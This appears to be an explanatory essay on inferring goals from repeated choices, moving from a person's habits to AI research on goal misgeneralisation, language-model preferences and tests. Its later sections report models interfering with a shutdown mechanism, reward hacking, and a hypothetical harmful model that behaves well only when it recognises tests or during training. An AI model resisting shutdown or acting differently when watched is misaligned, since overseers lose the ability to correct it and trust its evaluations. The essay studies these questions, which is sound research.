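The third step is the most damaging, because it means we can't even use simplicity to tell an aim from its exact opposite. The result holds only for reasonable programming languages. Someone could design a language that expressed the sensible account of Ana in a single character, but they would have to know that account first.

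Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, though they call this a conjecture and support it only informally. A sensible account has to state which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would include differences like that. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the policy doesn't seem to contain this extra information.

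Other measures of simplicity do no better. If the measure counts how long a program takes to run, the absurd pairs still rank among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the examples above, but somebody could meet that requirement with another absurd pair by applying the fixed rule to half of Ana's life and the tailor-made reward to the other half.

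### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example with ordinary motives, since a perfectly perverse planner is hard to take seriously. A woman is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold, giving up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards.

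She may want the money and think, from the probabilities, that her hand is better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a lot, and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. The two aims are opposites on this hand, but calling makes sense either way. Her call rules out only certain combinations of belief and aim. For example, if she wanted the money and was sure Bob had the tens, she would have folded.

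We could try to find out what she wants by watching her on other occasions, such as a hand where she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but say it works because we already assume a great deal about human minds. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as behaving rationally. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

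The reply works for daily life. Nobody seriously thinks that Ana hates food and eats three times a day by mistake. If her friend assumes that she is roughly competent at simple tasks and thinks much as he does, he can dismiss the perverse planner and the fixed rule. But the same assumptions allow for habit, inattention and weakness of will, so they don't rule out Ana's own account, that she loves novelty and turns left without thinking. The theorem's moderate cases, in which a normal person has a normal failing, are therefore a more serious problem for the argument from habit than the extreme ones.

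Knowing the failings in advance would help him, just as allowing for temptation helped explain the walkers who gave in to doughnuts. He could also learn how Ana plans by watching her when her aim is clear, such as when she is running for a train, but he would then have to assume that she plans her commute the same way.

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online proposal for teaching AI systems what people want, uses people's views about their own decisions. It notes that when what people say conflicts with what they do, an AI system could reasonably treat either as the true preference. It suggests starting from what people do, and counting an influence as a bias only if the person would disown it. If Ana said she didn't want her front door to determine which way she walked, the friend could discount the left turn. The proposal acknowledges that an AI system could steer these answers by choosing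 its questions, and a friend trying to prove a theory could do the same.

### When a means looks like an end

An observer who is right about how an agent plans can still mistake an instrumental aim for an ultimate one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

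Their three-state example shows how serious the mistake can be. Ana's holidays can stand in for the states. A day at home is worth 0 to her, a day in an airport is worth −1, and a day in a country she has never seen is worth 100. Each day at home, there is a 1% chance of a cheap flight, which puts her in the airport the next day. The day after that she is abroad, and then she goes home. An assistant decides each day whether she moves on or stays where she is, but it can't keep her abroad.

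The best policy is always to move on. Ana then spends 100 of every 102 days at home, one in the airport and one abroad, for an average value of 99 ÷ 102, or about 0.97 a day. But suppose the assistant has noticed that she goes to the airport whenever she can, and it scores a day there at 5. By its scoring, moving on averages (5 + 100) ÷ 102, or about 1.03 a day, while staying in the airport averages 5. So it keeps her there for good, at a true value of −1 a day, the worst possible average. A score of 1 would have been enough to cause this.

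The assistant has confused reward with value, which includes rewards still to come. By the formulas in the paper's extended version, being in the airport is worth about 97 points more to Ana than being at home, because the trip is about to begin. Being abroad is worth only about 99 points more than being at home. If the assistant scored each state by a weighted average of true reward and value, a weight of just over 2% on value would strand her. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the weight is, if the final reward is large enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough.

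In a common method of learning rewards, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. The method assumes that they consider only the rewards within each stretch. If they also consider what is likely to come next, and each stretch is a single step, the method learns value instead of reward, given enough data. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of the two.

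Reward shaping also moves reward from ends to means, but it does not cause this harm. A shaped reward function subtracts the airport bonus when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing by waiting there, whereas the assistant's mistaken score gives the reward again every day.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat. They cite an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

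The argument from habit has a serious problem, because people often repeat a means many more times than they reach the end it serves. Someone may practise scales every day for one concert a year. If Ana works 240 days to pay for two weeks abroad, an observer who counts days will wrongly conclude that work is her ultimate aim.

### Exploring without curiosity

Ana's friend could have made the same mistake if Ana had tried a different street every morning. The friend might have credited her with valuing novelty for its own sake, when she could have been looking for the quickest route. In the dinner problem, someone with no taste for novelty tried almost as many new dishes as someone who had one.

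*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book about superintelligent AI, contrasts people, who enjoy finding things out and value knowledge for itself, with a machine that could investigate just as much by estimating how useful each piece of information is likely to be. Such a machine could even look into odd things for no obvious reason, if experience had taught it that doing so is sometimes useful.

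The essay's example is an AI system that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind once. When further improvements became negligible, it would eat only the best one until the end of time. An observer during the first million years would have excellent evidence, by the standards of the argument from habit, that the system loved variety.

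The essay's further claim that calculation is the *most likely* way for a superintelligence to explore is speculation, and the friend doesn't need it. He only needs calculation to be possible, since an agent could then explore without wanting novelty. To tell the two apart, he should look for exploration that can't be useful later, such as Ana ordering an unfamiliar dish on her last night in town.

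### Securing the outcome another way

An observer who can intervene has a more direct method. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants intends them to grow if she wouldn't bother watering them were they certain to grow anyway.

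The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. A man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

To apply the definition without looking inside the agent's mind, an observer guarantees the outcome by other means and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. Outcome devaluation instead makes the outcome worthless while the action still leads to it. Ward and colleagues have also tried their test on trained AI systems.

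Ana's friend could test her excuses this way. If she says she takes her usual street for the pastry, he can have the same pastry delivered to her desk every morning. If she says the familiar walk leaves her mind free for new ideas, he can arrange a quiet half-hour for her at the office. Once she is sure to get the outcome anyway, the old street no longer has an advantage, and someone who values novelty should start trying other streets. If she does, her excuse was probably true, and perhaps her stated aim was too.

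If she keeps turning left, the friend learns less than he might expect, because she may have several reasons, any one of which is enough to keep her on the street. Ward and colleagues allow for this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that changes the behaviour when all of them are secure. With three possible reasons there are seven sets to try, and with ten there are 1,023. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

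She may also keep turning left out of habit. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test finds an agent's real intentions if the agent responds to every change in the best possible way and drops an action as soon as it has no advantage. Someone acting out of habit may do neither. If Ana first chose the street for the pastry and now walks it automatically, the delivery won't change her route, and the friend will wrongly conclude that the pastry was never the reason. The test is therefore least reliable for habitual behaviour, which is where the argument from habit starts.

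The intervention's results also depend on what Ana believes. If she doesn't trust the delivery to arrive, she won't regard the pastry as secured. The intervention may also change what she wants, because getting a pastry at her desk every morning could put her off pastries. It could also make her wonder why her friend is interested in her route.

The test also does not separate ultimate aims from instrumental ones, because it counts both as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine as well as deliver the cup. To find out whether Alice eats vegetables for their own sake, an observer would have to guarantee her health whatever she ate. If she switched to ice cream, the vegetables were a means. The observer could then test health the same way, by guaranteeing whatever she wants to be healthy *for*, and so on up the chain. An aim that survives every such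 test is a good candidate for an ultimate one, but no one can guarantee certain outcomes near the top, such as a long life or her children's respect.

These tests don't rule out the perverse planner. An Ana who hated pastries and reliably chose what she hated would respond to the delivery exactly as a pastry-lover would, because the two have the same policy in every situation, including those her friend sets up. He can learn by experiment that pastries affect which street she takes, but he needs his ordinary assumptions about people to conclude that she likes them.

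## What do repeated choices show about an AI system's goals?

Repeated choices show what an AI system tends to do in situations like those where researchers have watched it, but it may pursue something different elsewhere. Some systems have succeeded at a task thousands of times while pursuing the wrong goal, and nobody could tell until the surroundings changed. Researchers can check for this because they can change a system's surroundings whenever they like.

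### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a simple video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. After training, the agents reliably reached the coin in levels with many different layouts.

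The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin used to be. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In training, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that just moved right would have made the same moves, so nobody could have told them apart by watching. Every successful level was equally likely under either goal (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a million more would have added no evidence. Varying the layouts didn't help, because the coin's position never changed. Training also rewarded both goals equally, so the agent could end up with whichever was easier to learn, which seems to have been moving right.

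*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. For example, an AI system trained on labels that are always correct could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give. The two goals lead to different predictions only when the system meets a case that would fool the human.

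Even after the coin has moved, counting how often an agent gets it can wrongly suggest that the agent wants coins. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Suppose an agent that wanted coins would get 95% of them, and one that ignored them would get 55.5% by accident. Each coin the agent gets is then only 1.7 times as likely if it wants coins, while each coin it misses is 8.9 times as likely if it ignores them.

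"Moving right" was only a guess about the goal too, since the agents might have wanted to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The three candidate goals predict the following behaviour:

| Goal | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved | End wall that lets the agent through |
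|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Goes through the wall |

In another of their games, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened with one. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they had already collected. The trainers intended keys to be only a means of opening chests, but an observer who thought the agents treated them that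 way would have been wrong.

Sometimes training leaves the right goal unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the trainers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow objects, and the training fit either goal.

### Making the goal show itself

The simplest remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to vary whatever might be confusing the agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins throughout the level.

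This remedy doesn't always work so quickly. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers then trained it with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner, it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Trainers also have to anticipate the confusion, which is harder than suspecting the coin's position after seeing the result, because a real task has many features that happen to occur together.

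A more general approach is to search for the situations in which an agent does worst. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.1% of the best possible average score, so training that rewards a high average barely discourages it. But on a level where it misses the coin, its regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) is as large as it can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can happen when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were less prone to the problem than the standard method, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

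It may also be possible to predict an agent's goals from its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal object. The other 96 had a second round of training with a goal object that could differ from the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had pursued in training.

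The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agents chose by the softmax rule. Under this rule, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring by odds of 3 to 1, and a ring over a diamond by 2 to 1, should choose the cross over the diamond by 6 to 1. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairings that the researchers had held back. Training had not required such orderly choices, since an agent had only ever had one goal object at a time.

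An agent can therefore have a consistent ranking that nobody intended. After a second round of training, agents still valued features of their first goal object, even when the second lacked them, and reversing the order of the two rounds could change the result considerably. The agents were a little like Ana, who still likes a street that used to have a good bakery, in that their choices partly reflected rewards they no longer got. These were small networks in simple mazes, so the detailed patterns may not carry over to language models. But companies also train language models in several stages, so it is worth checking whether early goals persist there too.

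### Do language models have preferences?

Language models choose consistently when researchers give them options, but it is less clear how much we can infer about the models' values from those choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

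They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome had an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.25, for example, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time. This fitted larger models' answers better than smaller ones'. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of triples, whereas a model that chose at random would do so in 25%.

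Two further tests bear more directly on goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers also described situations that differed in how likely they were to lead to a better or worse outcome. Larger models tended to rank these situations by their likely outcomes, as an agent would if it valued the situations as means to those outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

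Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each option and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They said the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

### What happens when a model can say "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result about lives came from forcing GPT-4o to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points, so GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, and it again ranked some countries above others. The second added a neutral middle point, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

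This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the question, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o has no such preference. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and "all lives matter equally" is the acceptable answer here. A biased person would probably choose the neutral option too. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating how many lives GPT-4o would trade, as the original experiment did. A model that only breaks ties in a consistent way should switch to the other option as soon as it saves a few more people. If it doesn't switch until the ratio reaches ten to one, it is doing more than breaking ties, at least when it has to choose.

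Khan and colleagues' other experiments raise a broader problem, because models' answers changed with how they were asked. The researchers gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by listing the possible answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between different countries' average human answers. In another test, models compared cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Telling the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager or a job applicant significantly changed its ratings on three of the six values tested.

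Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes some of this noise but can also hide what a model is doing. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent, even though it had never compared them. Rubinstein and Salant describe a similar chooser, who always takes the file on top.

### What models say and what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues accept that they mainly measured stated preferences, since a model that says it would prefer a parrot doesn't get one. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han tried to compare statements with choices. They asked models about a principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then described a particular case in which the model controlled a runaway trolley. A difference between the two answers would show that models apply their principles inconsistently,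 but as *AI Revealed Preferences* points out, the trolley is hypothetical too, so the model has only answered a more detailed question.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose 900 times between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, models usually chose fewer items more often if the task was tedious. The difference was generally larger in more capable models, although among the nine that didn't reason before answering, this trend could have been due to chance.

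The researchers call this "tedium aversion", but avoiding mistakes could also explain it. The tedious tasks all had right answers, unlike the creative ones, so a model aiming to avoid mistakes would also choose 20 Roman numerals over 40 but would have less reason to avoid writing extra metaphors. A tedious task with no wrong answers, such as listing random words, would help to separate the two explanations.

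In a second experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and had to answer one from each pair. Some were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made up to produce writing similar to what models wrote when they could write whatever they liked. Nearly every model chose these more often than any category of questions from real people. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. By the usual Elo formula, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

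This is better evidence than a survey, but calling it "leisure" overstates what the experiment shows. A person's leisure is something she enjoys or finds restful. A model may choose these questions because they lead to the kind of text it produces most readily, in which case the free writing and the choices are two measures of the same tendency. What models do with free time also depends on the tools they have. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, most often about memory and attention. When they had web access and could run programs, different models did quite different things. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

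Economists give people the outcomes they choose because they can assume that people care about those outcomes. Someone who picks the worse of two lotteries loses money. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that their experiment follows the same logic, since a model has to do the task it picks. But this gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. They mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by using the models' preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect. This suggests caution, because an agent that won't work harder for something it prefers may not want it very much.

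Other studies they cite also find gaps between what models say and what they do. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models report nearly identical values, far more alike than people's, but often don't act in line with them. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. So a model's account of its values, like Ana's, is weak evidence of what it will do, although a model may have learned its account from people's writing rather than from observing itself.

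### Repetition in language models

Language models also repeat choices, and we can sometimes find out why. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model a bandit problem described in words. The model was in a room with several coloured buttons that gave uncertain rewards, and it had to earn as much as it could in 50 presses. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. They soon stopped trying new buttons and kept pressing the best one they had found.

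The researchers tested whether repetition itself affected the models by inventing histories in which someone had pressed one button up to 100 times, regardless of its rewards. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time, but it mostly chose whichever button had given the best rewards so far.

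The two models could look equally repetitive, but for different reasons. The small one kept pressing a button even when the reward was poor, much like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to dislike. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit is left over from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue existing text. If "green" has appeared 50 times in a row, the next word is quite likely to be "green" too. The large model did respond to rewards, so its repetition is some evidence of what it was trying to get. Its mistake was more like that of the London commuters, who kept to a reasonable route without finding out whether there was a better one.

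The large model could even work out what it should have been doing. The researchers asked it to use a standard method that scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus, which shrinks the more often the button is tried. In its written calculations, the model identified the right button 87% of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. Writing a correct calculation and choosing an action may be partly separate skills. This is a simpler explanation than weakness of will, which we might suspect in a person, since it is hard to see what would be tempting the model.

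Further training on the task with reinforcement learning reduced the repetition. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, and it rose further when the researchers added a bonus of 1 point for each new button it tried. Ana would get the same kind of bonus from a new dish if she valued novelty for its own sake. But as with the AI system that sampled cheesecakes, the extra exploring doesn't show that the model now valued novelty itself.

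These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models and let them choose their own goals. In their game, a player picks one of six potions to brew, then guesses its ingredients and their order. After some practice, the player has 144 turns and can attempt any potion on each turn. A surprise test on all the potions follows. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times and compared them with 175 people.

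People repeated their previous potion 54% of the time on average, and gradually learned several recipes. They got 40% of their potions right while choosing freely and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself about as much as people did and scored almost perfectly in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, although it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

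Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition a form of "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That may be a little harsh, because nobody had told the players about the test, so repeating a recipe was a sensible way to succeed on each turn. The people gave up easy successes to attempt potions they might get wrong, even though nobody paid them for learning the recipes, which is good evidence that many of them wanted to learn. GPT-5's repetition is evidence that it wasn't pursuing learning for its own sake in this game, though the researchers had set it to reason as little as possible.

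Some of the models' behaviour looks more like a side effect of training than the pursuit of an aim. Gemini, Claude and Centaur (a model trained on data from psychology experiments) tended to prefer the first potion on the list, a preference unrelated to succeeding or learning. Different runs of the same model were also very similar, so fifty runs of GPT-5 are more like fifty observations of one person than observations of fifty people. They are accurate evidence of what this model does in this game, but weak evidence about AI systems in general.

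Outcome devaluation, which tests whether an agent keeps pursuing an outcome that has lost its value, can help distinguish an aim from a leftover habit. The small Gemma model in effect failed this test when it kept choosing a button that gave poor rewards. The test works less well for goals like learning, because researchers can't easily make learning worthless to a model.

### Disputes over motives

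People disagree most about AI systems' motives when the behaviour looks threatening. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down while working through maths problems. This looked like self-preservation to many people. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had to finish the problems but also allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that several models still sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

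A model that aims to keep running and a model that aims to finish its task would both resist being shut down halfway through it. Clearer instructions help to distinguish them, because they change what counts as doing the task well but don't make shutdown any less final. The models that complied are therefore poor examples of self-preservation. Those that didn't may have been aiming to survive, or may have followed the instruction to finish the problems too rigidly. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing that another system would finish the problems and seeing whether the resistance stopped.

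In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that both fields have relied too much on striking anecdotes, been too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects, and often lacked proper controls. Their warning is fair for single incidents, and the shutdown dispute shows how much one control condition can change the interpretation, but neither shows that the worrying interpretation is always wrong.

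In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat training as a selection process, in which a motive gains influence over a model if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A model might want reward itself, or it might want some later outcome and behave well so that training leaves it in a position to pursue that outcome. It might also have a mix of drives and habits that happened to work. These very different motives could all produce excellent behaviour throughout training, just as wanting the coin and moving right did, so an observer has to rely on other evidence, such as which motive is easiest to learn.

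### Rerunning a model and looking inside it

A model is in some ways much easier to study than Ana, because researchers can restart it as often as they like, while her friend can't send her back to the first morning to see whether she would choose the same street again. The restarted model has no memory of its earlier choices, so if it makes the same choice again, it can't be copying what it did last time.

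Researchers can often measure a language model's preference without repeating the choice. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so when it has to answer "A" or "B", researchers can read both probabilities directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this method to study how models choose between investments. It argues that a model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's because researchers can see the process that turns options into a choice. If a model gives "A" a probability of 88% and "B" 12%, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 2. Under the softmax rule, this equals β times the difference in utility between the two options. Ana's friend would need to observe her on hundreds of independent mornings to estimate her probabilities that accurately. Even then, he would only know her policy more precisely,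 and many aims can fit the same policy.

A model's internal workings can provide evidence about its goals that its choices don't. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict a model's utility for an outcome from the numbers inside the network as it read the outcome's description. In the largest models, this worked almost as well as fitting utilities to the choices. The network therefore contains information about the model's utilities, but this doesn't prove that the model uses that information to choose. To show that, researchers would need to alter the internal numbers and see whether the choices changed as expected.

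Internal evidence about an agent's goals can mislead, because the component that seems to represent its values may not be the one that controls what it does. The CoinRun agents had two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall, and that a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. Someone who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall whenever it could.

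### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites several studies which found that recent models often recognise tests. The researchers think this matters less for their own results, because a model has to do the task it chooses and it is far from obvious which choice a tester would want. That argument is reasonable for a choice between Roman numerals and metaphors, but less reassuring for tests of honesty or obedience, where the right answer is usually obvious.

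Recognising a test can have the same effect as the coin's fixed position. If a model with a harmful aim behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested, and it can recognise every test, its good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a harmless model passes every test, while a harmful one fails any test it doesn't recognise. If the harmful model recognises each test with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing them all favours harmlessness by a ratio of about 170. If the probability is 99.9%, the ratio is only 1.1. Making the tests more realistic would therefore help much more than running more of the same ones.

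### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence because it can suggest motives that nobody had thought to test, but it doesn't always match what the model does. In a study by Schmied and colleagues, a large model wrote correct calculations and then usually pressed a different button from the one they supported. Someone who read only the calculations would have expected the model to explore much more than it did.

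Asking a model for its reasons can also change its choices. When Khan and colleagues told models to explain themselves before rating the cover letters, the ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural values. In Molinaro and colleagues' potion game, when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered directly, it repeated itself about as often as people did, but when it reasoned step by step, it repeated itself less often than they did. The researchers suggest that reasoning helped it find the recipes sooner, which left more turns for moving between potions. Having a model think aloud therefore doesn't show how repetitive it is when it answers directly.
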